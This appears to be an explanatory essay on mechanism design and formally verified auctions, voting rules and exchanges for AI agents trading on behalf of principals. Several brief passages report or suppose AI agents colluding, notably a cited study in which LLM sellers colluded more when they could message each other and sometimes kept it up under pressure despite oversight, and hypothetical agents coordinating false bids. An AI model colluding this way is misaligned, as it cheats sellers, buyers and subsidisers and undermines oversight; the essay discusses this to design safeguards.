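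The theorem concerns lies by a single voter. If only one of the last two voters switches to B, A and B tie with four votes each. If the rule breaks ties in B's favour, that voter gains by switching. If it breaks them in A's favour, a single voter can gain in a different election, where the honest votes are four for A, four for B and one for C. The voter for C, who ranks the candidates C, B, A, can elect B by voting for B instead.

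In Nipkow's Isabelle version, a voting rule is manipulable if, for some list of honest rankings, a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's ranking stays the same. The theorem applies to rules that pick one winner for every combination of strict rankings, where at least three candidates can win. Any such rule that is not manipulable is a dictatorship.

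The proof turns the voting rule into a ranking rule and then uses Arrow's theorem. The ranking rule places A above B if A wins the vote when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with each voter's order between them unchanged. If nobody can gain by lying, a winner must stay the winner as long as no voter moves another candidate above the winner. This implies that the pairwise results form a ranking, and that the ranking rule satisfies unanimity and independence. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking rule has a dictator, and the dictator's favourite must win under the original voting rule.

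There are several ways to avoid this problem. With only two candidates, a majority vote is strategy-proof, but somebody has to choose the two. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also strategy-proof, because a voter whose ballot is drawn wants their real favourite on it. But in the example above, a random draw would elect B only a third of the time.

A more useful way around the problem is to restrict preferences. Suppose five members of a marketplace vote on the deadline for refunds from escrow, and their favourites are 12, 24, 36, 48 and 96 hours. Each likes a deadline less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, which economists call single-peaked preferences. If the contract uses the median, the deadline is 36 hours. The member who wants 96 can't raise it by asking for more, and asking for less than 36 would lower it. The same reasoning covers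 the other members, so the rule is strategy-proof. If the contract used the average instead, the member who wants 96 could get it by asking for 360. The median is also majority consistent, since three of the five prefer 36 hours to any longer deadline and three prefer it to any shorter one.

However, the guarantee covers only people with preferences of that shape. A member might want either a very short deadline or a very long one, and dislike everything in between. A ballot with space for only one number would not reveal this, so the contract's proof would rest on an assumption that nobody had checked. The three firms' rankings can't all be single-peaked, because however the suppliers are ordered along a line, one firm ranks the middle one last. Money provides a more dependable restriction on preferences, because practically everybody would rather pay less for the same thing. This is why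 a second-price auction can be strategy-proof without a dictator.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Even with money, the rules of an ordinary sale can't guarantee every desirable property. In the example of Ada's bicycle, suppose the price is not yet fixed. The bicycle is worth v to Ben, and c is the lowest amount Ada would accept for it. Each knows only their own number and regards the other's as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, measured in hundreds of euros.

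An efficient rule makes the sale whenever v > c. The expected gain is

∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵛ (v − c) dc dv = ∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6

or about 16.67 euros. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule can achieve this gain with voluntary participation and no outside subsidy, even if it needs to be only Bayesian incentive compatible. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent and that each party's money is worth the same to them however much they have. The exact distributions don't matter, but, as Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes, it must be uncertain whether there are gains from trade. If Ben's value were certain to be above 60 euros and Ada's cost below 50, they could simply fix a price of 55.

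The theorem holds because traders need a financial incentive to be honest. Suppose Ben understates the bicycle's value to him by a small amount d. The rule then treats him like a buyer with that lower value, but he gains an extra d whenever the sale goes ahead. To keep him honest, the rule must leave him at least as much surplus when he tells the truth. Under an efficient rule, Ben buys with probability v, the chance that c is below v, so his expected surplus must rise with v at the rate v. It can't start below zero, or he would stay out, so it must be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of v. By symmetry, Ada also needs at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but the sale creates an average surplus of only 1/6.

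A subsidy can supply the rest if Ben pays c, Ada receives v and an outsider covers the difference. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so the rule is efficient and strategy-proof. If v is 70 euros and c is 50, Ben pays 50, Ada receives 70 and the outsider pays 20. On average the outsider pays 16.67 euros, which is the whole gain from the trade. Ada and Ben could also cheat the outsider together, and two AI agents that can talk to each other might well discover how. If Ben reports 100 and Ada reports 0, he pays nothing and she receives 100 euros, which they can share.

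Otherwise Ada and Ben have to accept some lost trades. Suppose the rule allows a sale only if v exceeds c by at least t. Repeating the calculation shows that they need (1 − t)³/3 on average to stay honest, while the sales create (1 − t)²(1 + 2t)/6. These are equal when t = 1/4, which gives an expected gain of 9/64, or about 14.06 euros. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, one can compute the highest gain that any honest and voluntary rule can reach. In this case it is also 9/64, about 84 per cent of the full amount. If Ben values the bicycle at 70 euros and Ada at 50, this rule forbids the sale. The contract also has to stop them from making a private deal afterwards, because expecting one would give them less reason to report honestly.

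They could also fix the price at 50 euros in advance and trade only if both agree. A sale then happens a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 50 euros per sale, or 12.50 euros per attempted trade.

| Rule | Expected gain | Outside money | When honesty pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised sale | 16.67 euros (100%) | 16.67 euros | Always |
| Sale only if v exceeds c by 25 euros | 14.06 euros (84%) | None | On average |
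| Fixed price of 50 euros | 12.50 euros (75%) | None | Always |

The fixed price looks like the better of the two unsubsidised rules for a provable contract. The proof that honesty is best under the 25-euro rule assumes that the two values are evenly spread between 0 and 100, which may be false. The fixed price makes honesty best for any distribution. A badly chosen price would prevent more trades, but it would not give anyone a reason to lie.

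Some deals escape the theorem because they don't meet its assumptions. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) deals with goods that the parties already own jointly. Suppose Ada and Ben each own half of the bicycle, and their values for the whole bicycle are again evenly spread between 0 and 1. Each could turn out to be the buyer or the seller, so they have less to gain by misreporting their values in one direction. By the calculation above, honesty then requires 1/12, which is less than the 1/6 that an efficient division creates. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption about money. It shows that if people would pay more for the good when they are richer, efficient trade is possible so long as their preferences are not too sensitive to their private information. It also cites earlier proofs that the losses disappear as the number of buyers and sellers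 grows, so a large marketplace can get closer to full efficiency than two agents bargaining alone.

### What machine-checking exposed

Researchers have machine-checked Arrow's theorem in at least three proof assistants. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2008) gives Isabelle versions of two of Geanakoplos's proofs and derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the second. Freek Wiedijk checked Arrow's theorem in Mizar. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Souther, 2021), a forum post, announced a Lean proof by Souther and Benjamin Davidson. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library that contains both theorems and more than 1,300 other results and supporting lemmas.

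The theorems were correct, but some of the published proofs had gaps. Nipkow found that Geanakoplos's third proof, in a 2001 report, skipped several cases in its central lemma, and wrote to him about it. Kerber and colleagues say that the version published in 2005 resolved the problems, but Nipkow says it still left out a case. A 2007 textbook chapter by Noam Nisan had a similar gap. When Nipkow asked about it, Nisan replied that the missing case could not occur, but he had confused two different lists of rankings. All of these gaps could be filled without changing the theorem. The work also showed that Arrow's theorem does not need a finite number of alternatives, which many textbooks assume.

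Arrow's original statement of his theorem contained a more serious mistake, which was found without a computer. The statement was false for more than three candidates, as Holliday and colleagues point out. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) describes how Blau found errors in the original proofs and Arrow then changed the theorem's conditions. Richard Routley later called the standard textbook proofs invalid and offered a generalisation to infinite populations, but that also had a counterexample. Such errors in one of the best-known results in economics are a good reason to machine-check claims about a new contract that only a few people will read.

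Machine-checking matters more as proofs get longer. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) concerns rules that combine several rankings into one. A computer found much of the proof, and the readable version of that part takes more than 20 pages and applies strategy-proofness over 3,000 times. The researchers checked the result in Isabelle, so readers need to trust only the formal statement of the conditions. In *EconCSLib*, a separate Lean library with the same name, Garg (2026) warns that errors are most common in translating such statements from the original text.

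The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not yet seem to have a machine-checked proof. Bei and colleagues do not list it among their completed results. It is harder to formalise than the voting theorems because it involves continuous probability, which Garg describes as especially challenging in Lean. In related work, *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) reports a formal proof of Bayesian incentive compatibility for a different and quite complicated mechanism. Garg estimates that formalising a whole paper with a language model now uses about a week's allowance on a 200-dollar monthly subscription, so a proof may appear soon.

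Computers can also find impossible combinations that nobody has noticed. Kerber and colleagues describe a study in which Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss encoded 20 conditions from the literature on ranking sets of objects. They searched about a million combinations of conditions and problem sizes in roughly a day and found 84 impossibility theorems. One theorem covers four conditions that other economists had published as the exact description of a particular ranking method. With four or more objects, no method can satisfy all four. People drafting a contract could run the same kind of search on their own list of properties, using two or three participants and a few outcomes, before asking anyone to write a program that satisfies them.

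## Encoding an auction

A second-price auction sells an item to the highest bidder for the amount of the second-highest bid. It makes a good first example because the rule is strategy-proof and short enough to encode in full. Suppose three AI agents bid for a cinema ticket that is worth 10 euros to Kim, 8 to Lars and 5 to Mina. If each agent bids what the ticket is worth to its principal, Kim's agent wins and pays 8 euros.

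### A specification for one item

That description doesn't settle what happens if two bids are equal, if nobody bids, or if a bid arrives late. A fuller specification could read:

A bid counts if it comes from a registered bidder, is at least the reserve price r, and reaches the contract by 12:00:00 on the contract's clock. If a bidder sends several such bids, only the last counts.

No bids count:    there is no sale, and nobody pays.
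One bid counts:   that bidder wins and pays r.
Several count:    the highest bidder wins and pays the highest bid among the others.
                  If the highest bids are equal, the lowest lottery number wins.
                  The contract draws lottery numbers before bidding opens.
```

The reserve price is the lowest price the seller will accept, say 2 euros. If the agents for Kim and Lars both bid 10 euros, the lottery picks one of them, who pays 10 euros. The contract uses its own clock so that nobody can backdate a bid, but an agent loses its chance if the network delays its message past the deadline, even if it sent the message on time.

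Published code often leaves such cases out or settles them by accident. In *A Proof-Carrying Code Approach to Certificate Auction Mechanisms*, Bai, Tadjouddine and colleagues wrote a second-price auction in Coq and assumed that no two bids are equal. If nobody bids, their program returns a default value in which agent 0 is the winner with a bid of 0. Unless a programmer checks for this case, a real bidder numbered 0 would appear to have won without bidding.

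### The proof that honesty is best

Take any one bidder, and let m be the highest bid that counts from anyone else, or r if there is none. The bidder wins with a bid above m, loses with a bid below m, and pays m on winning. The bidder's own bid has no effect on m. If the item is worth v to the bidder, there are three cases:

- If v is above m, an honest bid wins and gains v − m. Any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and gains nothing.
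- If v is below m, an honest bid loses and gains nothing. Any other bid either loses as well or wins at a price above v.
- If v equals m, the bidder gains nothing whether they win or lose.

With values of 10, 8 and 5, and honest bids from the other two agents, the gains in euros are:

| Principal | Value | m | Honest bid | Higher bid | Lower bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 (bids 12) | 0 (bids 7) |
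| Lars | 8 | 10 | 0 | −2 (bids 11) | 0 (bids 6) |
| Mina | 5 | 10 | 0 | −5 (bids 11) | 0 (bids 3) |

The proof holds even if the other bidders are dishonest or foolish, since they affect the result only through m. It also holds for any tie-breaking rule, because a bid equal to m gains either v − m or nothing, and an honest bid always gains the larger of the two.

If the winner paid their own bid instead, Kim's agent would gain nothing by bidding 10 euros but would gain 1.99 euros by bidding 8.01. To choose that lower bid, though, it would have to guess what Lars's agent would bid.

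### Several goods at once

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, extends this idea to auctions in which people can bid on combinations of goods. It chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids, and then charges each winner for what their presence costs everyone else. Bidder i pays

pᵢ = Aᵢ − Bᵢ

where Aᵢ is the highest total that the other bidders could reach if i had stayed away, and Bᵢ is the total of the others' bids in the allocation that the rule chose. In the ticket auction, the others could have reached 8 without Kim and get nothing when Kim wins, so Kim pays 8 − 0 = 8.

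Suppose a town rents out two market stalls. A baker offers 10 euros for both and has no use for just one. A florist offers 7 for the first stall, and a potter offers 6 for the second. The florist and the potter together offer 13, so they win. Without the florist, the best total would have been the baker's 10, and the potter's bid is 6, so the florist pays 10 − 6 = 4. Likewise, the potter pays 10 − 7 = 3.

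Honesty is still the best policy. If the goods that bidder i receives are worth vᵢ to them, their gain is

vᵢ − pᵢ = (vᵢ + Bᵢ) − Aᵢ

Bidder i can't affect Aᵢ. The part in brackets is the total value of the allocation, counting i's true value and everyone else's bids. The rule maximises this total when i bids honestly, so i can't gain by lying.

The outcome has every property that people usually prove about this rule. The town allocates neither stall twice, no price is negative, nobody pays more than they bid, the stalls go to the people who value them most, and no single bidder can gain by lying. But the town gets only 7 euros, although the baker offered 10, and with other bids it can get even less. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one bidder offers 2 for a pair of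 goods and two others each offer 2 for either good. The two others win and pay nothing, which is consistent with the theorem that no price is negative.

The town could add a clause requiring the winners to pay at least as much as any offer it turns down. The florist and the potter might then split the missing 3 euros, so that the florist pays 5.50 and the potter 4.50. But if the florist bid 5 instead of 7, the two would still win, and the same calculation would lower the florist's price to 4.50. So the clause gets the town its 10 euros when everyone bids honestly, but it also gives the florist a reason to underbid. A town that cares mainly about income should therefore ask for a proof about income before it agrees to VCG.

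The guarantee of honesty also covers only bidders acting alone. Suppose the stalls are worth only 4 euros to the florist and 3 to the potter, so the baker should get both. If the florist and the potter agree to bid 10 each, they win, and each pays 10 − 10 = 0. One person with two agents could do the same by registering them as separate bidders, so registration needs to identify the principal behind each agent.

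The auction is also difficult to run in practice, because 20 stalls give over a million combinations to bid on and the program has to find the allocation with exactly the highest total. If it chose one that was only nearly best, the argument for honest bidding would fail, because a bidder might gain by misreporting in a way that led the program to a better allocation.

### What researchers have verified

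Caminati and colleagues used Isabelle to study whether VCG gives one well-defined outcome for each set of bids. They divided this into three claims: every valid set of bids produces an outcome; no outcome allocates the same good twice, allocates goods that aren't for sale or sets a negative price; and no set of bids produces two different outcomes. Ties could make the last claim false, so their rule assigns random numbers to the possible combinations of goods and picks the tied allocation whose numbers have the highest sum.

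They wrote the important definitions twice. One version follows the textbooks and defines the winning allocation as the one with the highest total. The other is an algorithm that lists the possible allocations and compares them. They needed the second version because Isabelle can't generate a program from a definition that gives no method for finding the answer. In 2013 they were still proving that the two versions agree. According to *Vickrey Clarke Groves*, the later entry in an online archive of Isabelle proofs, the properties also hold for the generated program. Somebody still has to write the code that reads bids from a website and passes them to the program in the right format, and Caminati and colleagues warn that this code is unverified and could introduce errors.

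None of those claims concerns incentives. In *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues formally verified that VCG is truthful, as one step in a proof about a more complicated mechanism. They describe this as the first such verification. They wrote a program that calculates a bidder's gain and compared two runs of it. The bidder is honest in one run and may bid anything in the other, while everyone else's bids stay the same. They had to prove that the gain in the honest run is at least as large. Automatic solvers handled most of the steps in the larger proof, and the researchers completed the rest by hand in two proof assistants.

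A proof covers any number of bidders and any bids, so it scales much better than trying every case. Caminati and colleagues mention an earlier project that used exhaustive search to check that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. The search took more than an hour for four bidders with three possible bids each, which makes only 81 combinations.

Emilio Gallego Arias worked on the truthfulness proof and later criticised it with Jouvelot in *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design* (2022). They object that the proof relied on custom tools that produce no certificate for a small checker to verify, and that it assumed the existence of a VCG mechanism as an axiom. They had run into the problem while trying to write a VCG auction for a smart contract. Their Coq library proves that the second-price auction and a general version of VCG are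 truthful, and gives counterexamples showing that the auction in which winners pay their own bids is not. It also contains an efficient program for selling advertising slots on a page of search results, which they proved truthful by showing that it is a special case of general VCG.

One definition in the 2022 library shows why people should read definitions even when a checker has accepted the proofs. It calculates a winner's gain as value minus price, using natural numbers, which can't be negative, so in Coq 8 − 10 is 0. If Lars's agent bids 11 and pays 10 for a ticket worth 8, the library records that he broke even. The truthfulness theorem still holds, because honest bidders never make a loss, and counting dishonest bidders' losses as zero only makes dishonesty look better than it is. But the same definition would also let someone prove that no bidder ever loses money in any auction, even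 one that charged Lars 100 euros for the ticket.

General VCG in that library also assumed there is always a single best allocation. Jing and Jouvelot (2026), in *Abstract VCG*, handled ties for the advertising auctions and proved that their method keeps bidders truthful. The project's page, *mech.v*, still describes the code as work in progress and warns against using it for real applications.

Bei and colleagues have used Lean to verify the second-price auction, VCG and Myerson's optimal auction, which maximises the seller's expected income under certain assumptions about the bidders. They added no axioms of their own. Garg's separate library has 12,881 AI-written lines on auctions and related mechanisms, but he does not have people check the shared definitions, and a paper on auctions of combinations of goods is only partly formalised. Among work on less familiar designs, *Formal Verification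 of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) develops a logic for auctions in which sellers pay buyers to invite their friends.

A bidder's agent could check a proof before it joins an auction. In the scheme that Bai and colleagues proposed, the auctioneer publishes the rules with a Coq proof that honest bidding is best, and the agent runs a checker on the proof. In their description, the agent requests the checker from the auctioneer, but a dishonest auctioneer could supply one that accepts any proof. The agent should get its checker elsewhere, and preferably use two. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias note that Coq's core checker has about 10,000 lines of code and was not built to resist deliberate attacks, although ordinary users are very unlikely to meet a bug in it.

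### Trusting the auctioneer

Suppose Kim's agent has checked everything and bids 10. The auctioneer reads the sealed bids, invents a bidder and enters a bid of 9.99. The verified program correctly charges Kim 9.99 euros instead of 8. The proof covers what the program does with a list of bids, but not whether the bids are real. *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions* (2014) describes freedom from fictitious bids and freedom from collusion as more challenging to check than truthfulness.

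If winners pay their own bids, the auctioneer is no longer tempted to add a false bid, because it wouldn't raise Kim's price. But bidders then have a reason to bid less than their true value. In the standard model with three bidders whose values are independent and evenly spread between zero and some maximum, each should bid two thirds of their value, so Kim's agent would bid 6.67 euros. When those assumptions don't hold, the agent has to estimate how its rivals will bid, and a more capable agent will probably do this better.

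The other possibility is an ascending clock. The price rises until only one agent has not dropped out, and that agent pays the price at which the last rival left. Honest bidders get the same result as in the sealed second-price auction, but the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone. Say Lars's agent drops out at 8, and the auctioneer thinks Kim's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12. The auctioneer could pretend that another bidder remains and let the clock run to 9. Kim's agent would still be there with probability (12 − 9)/(12 − 8) = 3/4, and otherwise the ticket would go unsold. The expected income would therefore be 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 euros, less than the 8 already available.

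In general, letting the clock run from p to q brings in q(12 − q)/(12 − p) on average. This falls as q rises above 6, so an auctioneer who openly sets a reserve price of 6 never gains by inventing bidders later. This holds if an unsold ticket is worthless to the auctioneer and Kim's limit is secret. An auctioneer who also ran the server where Kim's agent stores its instructions could push the price to 9.99 without risk. The clock also requires several rounds of messages, whereas a sealed auction needs one.

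Cryptography offers a way to keep the sealed second-price auction. Each agent combines its bid with a long random number, runs them through a hash function and publishes the resulting fingerprint before the deadline. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reverse or to match with different data. After the deadline, the agents reveal their bids and random numbers, and the contract recomputes the fingerprints. The auctioneer now has to commit to any false bid before seeing Kim's. Without the random number, the auctioneer could compute the fingerprints of all 1,000 possible bids between 0.01 and 10 euros and look up Kim's.

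The auctioneer can still cheat by committing to false bids of 9 and 11, waiting for the others to reveal theirs, and then revealing only the 9, so that Kim pays 9 instead of 8. To prevent this, the contract can require a deposit with every bid and confiscate it if the bidder doesn't reveal the bid. The deposit must be larger than anything the auctioneer could gain, and it must not go to the auctioneer, who would then lose nothing. The auctioneer could still enter a single false bid and reveal it whatever happened, but the ticket would go unsold if that bid won.

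Revealing every bid also makes public that the ticket was worth 8 euros to Lars, which might hurt him the next time he buys one. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a checker verify that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The auctioneer could publish the winner, the price and a proof that both follow from the committed bids, and keep the losing bids private.

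The same technique can hide part of the rule. Suppose a seller has a secret price and will sell to a single buyer at that price if the buyer bids at least that much. Honest bidding is best whatever the price is, for the same reason as in the ticket auction. The seller commits to the price in advance and later proves that the result follows from it, so the buyer knows the seller did not choose the price after seeing the bid. If the sale fails, the buyer learns only that the price was higher than the bid. But the buyer has no assurance that the price is reasonable, because a secret price of 1,000 euros would pass every check.

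### Whether bidders act on the guarantee

A strategy-proof auction works as intended only if bidders believe that honesty is best. Barthe and colleagues cite interviews with parents in Denver and New Orleans, where officials had told families to rank schools in their true order of preference. Many parents had heard this advice, but few trusted it. In an Israeli system that matched psychology students to graduate programmes, nearly 20 per cent of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences, although honesty was the best strategy. Barthe and colleagues suggest giving users machine-checkable proofs as evidence. I suspect a Coq proof would not have persuaded many of those parents, but an AI agent can check one for them.

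Another approach is to make the safety of honest bidding easier to see. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) explain a stricter property called obvious strategy-proofness, which Li introduced in 2017. Whenever a bidder could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest must be at least as good as the best result of departing. The sealed second-price auction fails this test. Kim's worst result from an honest bid of 10 is to lose and gain nothing, while the best result from a bid of 12 is to win at the reserve price. The honest bid would also have won at that price, but Kim has to compare the two bids case by case to notice. The clock auction passes the test. When the price is 6, for example, dropping out gains Kim nothing, and staying in until 10 can't do worse.

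People bid more honestly with a clock. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, report that in Li's experiments about half of the play in sealed second-price auctions was honest and about 40 per cent involved bidding too high. They used published statistics from Li and a later study to estimate how far bids were from honest ones, as a percentage of the average honest bid. The figure was 9.3 per cent for sealed bids, 5.8 per cent for a clock that hid when rivals dropped out, and 3.5 per cent for one that showed it. These figures are reconstructions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

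Obvious strategy-proofness doesn't explain all of the improvement. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) describes a "passive clock", which displays a rising price but keeps the underlying game of the sealed auction. The passive clock is not obviously strategy-proof, but it closed about half the gap between the sealed auction and a clock that shows rivals dropping out. An auctioneer who needs sealed bids could therefore get some of the benefit by changing the display.

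Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with language models. Three copies of a model bid for an item, each with a private value drawn at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 49 dollars. The clock did not show when rivals dropped out. The average differences between bid and value, in dollars, were:

| Model | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
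| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low on average, whereas people tend to bid too high. Some sealed bids were 10 to 20 dollars away from the value. A prompt that laid out the possible results of a bid roughly halved the errors, while prompts to think about what opponents might believe made bidding worse overall. When the models' bids improved, their written plans did not show a matching improvement in understanding, so a principal should judge an agent by its bids, not its explanations.

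The researchers chose these old models because they make mistakes. More capable models already bid close to honestly, so a clock auction could improve their bidding only a little. Shah and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value in second-price auctions. Models still differ, as *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found in a sealed VCG auction, but AI bidders are probably becoming less likely to misunderstand the rule.

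AI agents respond to details of the rules that a drafter might consider minor. Shah and colleagues found that in an auction modelled on eBay, GPT-4o agents placed 63 per cent of the decisive bids in the last period when the deadline was fixed, but only 7 per cent when a late bid extended the deadline. People behave similarly on real sites. In an auction with visible bids, the clause about late bids therefore affects how much the agents learn about one another before the end.

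Better models may be more of a problem when they can cooperate against the seller or the buyers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as sellers in markets where both sides make offers. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight reduced collusion, but pressure to act urgently could still sustain it. More frequent colluders made less profit overall, so these agents were not very good at it. The experiments were short and covered only two models, neither recent. In the market-stall auction, collusion would take much less skill, since the florist's and potter's agents need only agree to bid 10 each. The contract could block messages during the auction, but the two agents could agree before they registered.

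## Encoding marketplace transactions

A marketplace has many sellers, unlike an auction, and a purchase involves three separate jobs: matching the buyer with a seller, exchanging the goods for money, and, if an AI agent is buying, showing the seller that the agent's principal authorised the purchase. Each job needs its own specification, because a proof about one gives no assurance about the others. For example, a marketplace can match two orders correctly and still leave the buyer's money stuck in escrow.

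### Matching buyers with sellers

Suppose three agents each want to buy an hour of computing, and they bid 10, 9 and 6 euros. Three other agents each have an hour to sell, and they ask for at least 4, 7 and 8 euros. If all trades must happen at the same price, at most two are possible. At 7.50 euros, for example, the buyers who bid 10 and 9 trade with the sellers who asked 4 and 7. A third trade would need a price that is both at most 6 and at least 8. If the agents bid and asked honestly, the total gain from the two trades is (10 + 9) − (4 + 7) = 8 euros.

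If each pair can have its own price, all six agents can trade. The marketplace pairs the bid of 10 with the ask of 8, 9 with 7, and 6 with 4. Each pair gains 2 euros, for a total of 6. This allows more trades than a single price would, but the total gain is smaller because the trades now include a buyer who values an hour at 6 euros and a seller who values it at 8.

An instruction to "match as many orders as possible" doesn't settle which of these the marketplace should do. An operator that charges a fee per trade would prefer three trades, while the participants as a group do better with two. With separate prices, the buyer who bid 10 also pays at least 8 euros for something the buyer who bid 6 gets for 6 or less, which gives buyers a good reason to bid low. A single price is probably better for most contracts among AI agents.

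Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Double Auctions*, wrote exact definitions of these requirements in Coq. A matching is a list of trades in which every price lies between the bid and the ask, and no order trades more than its stated quantity. They then define four properties:

- Uniform: all the trades have the same price.
- Fair: an order trades only if every more competitive order on its side trades in full. A higher bid or a lower ask is more competitive, and the earlier order wins a tie.
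- Maximum: no other matching trades a larger quantity.
- Optimal-uniform: no other uniform matching trades a larger quantity.

Sarswat and Singh had already shown in *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (2020) that a matching cannot always be both uniform and maximum. Their proofs dealt mainly with single-unit orders, while the later work covers orders of any size.

The verified program for a single price sorts the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest. It pairs them in order until it reaches a pair that can't trade, then sets the price for everyone at the ask in the last successful pair. Here it pairs 10 with 4 and 9 with 7, stops at 6 and 8, and sets the price at 7 euros. A second program finds the largest possible number of trades by starting with the highest asks instead. The researchers proved that both programs produce fair matchings and that each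 trades the largest quantity its type of matching allows. The development has about 450 lemmas and theorems.

These properties don't determine the price. Any price from 7 to 9 euros gives an optimal-uniform matching in the example. At 7 euros the buyers gain 5 euros in total and the sellers 3, while at 9 the buyers gain 1 and the sellers 7. At 8.50, the seller who asked 8 would be willing to trade but have no buyer, yet the matching still counts as fair. A drafter should therefore specify how to set the price, and could also require that nobody who would gain at that price is left out, which narrows the range to between 7 and 8 euros.

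The theorems also don't prove that traders have a reason to be honest. The seller who asked 7 could have asked 7.90, and the program would have set the price at 7.90. One way to make the rule strategy-proof is to cancel the least valuable trade and use its bid and ask as the prices. The buyer who bid 10 pays 9, the seller who asked 4 receives 7, and the marketplace keeps the difference of 2 euros. Neither trader can improve their price by lying. The total gain falls from 8 euros to 6, including the marketplace's share, but in a market with thousands of trades, losing one would hardly matter.

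### Checking real exchanges

Stock exchanges must follow matching rules but sometimes break them. Garg and Sarswat (2022) mention in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the New York Stock Exchange after one of its markets, NYSE Arca, failed to execute certain trades as its rules required. Traders see only a small part of what an exchange does, so such mistakes can go unnoticed.

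A regulator could run a verified program on the same orders and compare the results, but two correct programs may pair the buyers and sellers differently. Garg and colleagues proved that if two fair matchings trade the same total quantity, each order trades the same quantity in both. Suppose one bid traded more in matching M₁ than in M₂. Since the totals are equal, some other bid traded less in M₁ than in M₂. If the first bid is more competitive, M₂ is unfair, because it left that bid partly unfilled while the other traded. If the second bid is more competitive, M₁ is unfair for the same reason. The regulator therefore only needs to compare the quantity each order traded, not who traded with whom.

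The researchers ran this check on one day's opening trades in the 100 largest stocks on an unnamed stock exchange. It reported violations for three stocks. In each case the exchange had failed to match an offer to sell at any price, although it did match offers to buy at any price. The raw data also contained an update to each of these orders, with the final auction price and the exact time of the auction, to the microsecond. A trader could hardly have done that, so the researchers suspect that the exchange's own system created the updates. The exchange may have been following a rule that they didn't know about. When the exchange's records and the specification disagree, somebody has to find out which is wrong.

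During the day, most exchanges match each order as it arrives, so the result depends on the sequence of orders. If the three sellers in the example arrive first, the bid of 10 takes the ask of 4, the bid of 9 takes the ask of 7, and the bid of 6 goes unmatched. That gives two trades and a gain of 8 euros. If the sequence is ask 8, bid 10, ask 7, bid 9, ask 4, bid 6, each bid takes the only ask waiting, which gives three trades and a gain of 6 euros.

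Garg and Sarswat proved that three properties fix the outcome once the sequence of orders is known:

- No two waiting orders could trade with each other.
- A waiting order trades with a new arrival only if every more competitive waiting order trades in full.
- The exchange doesn't lose, invent or alter orders. An order that trades 3 of its 10 units waits with exactly 7, at the same price and with the same timestamp.

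Any two programs with these properties produce the same trades at every step. The researchers built a checker from a verified program and tried it on two real stocks. It found no mismatch in about 16,000 instructions for one stock, but found a mismatch in about 15,000 for the other because the records listed an instruction to delete an order before the order itself. The checker takes timestamps as given, so it would not detect an exchange that backdated a favoured agent's orders. It also can't directly handle iceberg orders, which show only part of their quantity to other traders.

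The original program took 4 hours and 20 minutes to process two million orders, which is too slow for busy markets. *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (Garg and Sarswat, 2024) presents a version that takes 20 seconds on two million randomly generated orders and under two minutes on ten million. The paper proves that this version gives the same output as the old program, so the earlier guarantees also apply to the new one.

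To do this they had to repair the specification of red-black trees, a data structure in Coq's standard library. The code was usable, but the specification was too weak to rely on. A lemma guaranteed only that the tree contained an item with the right key after an insertion. When the key is an order's identification number, that doesn't establish that the order still has the right price and quantity. The researchers proved the stronger statement they needed.

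### Trading with a pool

An automated market maker is a smart contract that holds reserves of two kinds of token, which other users have deposited, and trades with anyone at a price calculated from those reserves. A buyer therefore doesn't need to be matched with a seller who wants the opposite trade, as on an exchange.

Pusceddu and Bartoletti (2024), in *Formalizing Automated Market Makers in the Lean 4 Theorem Prover*, modelled a simplified version of Uniswap v2, one of the leading market makers. Its rule keeps the product of the two reserves constant. If the reserves are r₀ and r₁, a trader who pays in x of the first token receives y of the second:

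y = x · r₁ / (r₀ + x)

With this formula, (r₀ + x)(r₁ − y) = r₀r₁.

In their example, the pool holds 18 of token A and 6 of token B. Suppose each A is worth 3 euros elsewhere and each B is worth 4. A trader who sells the pool 3 B, worth 12 euros, receives 3 × 18 / (6 + 3) = 6 A, worth 18 euros, for a gain of 6 euros. Selling 6 B would bring in only 9 A, for a gain of 3 euros, because the price gets worse as the trade gets larger. Selling A to the pool would lose money.

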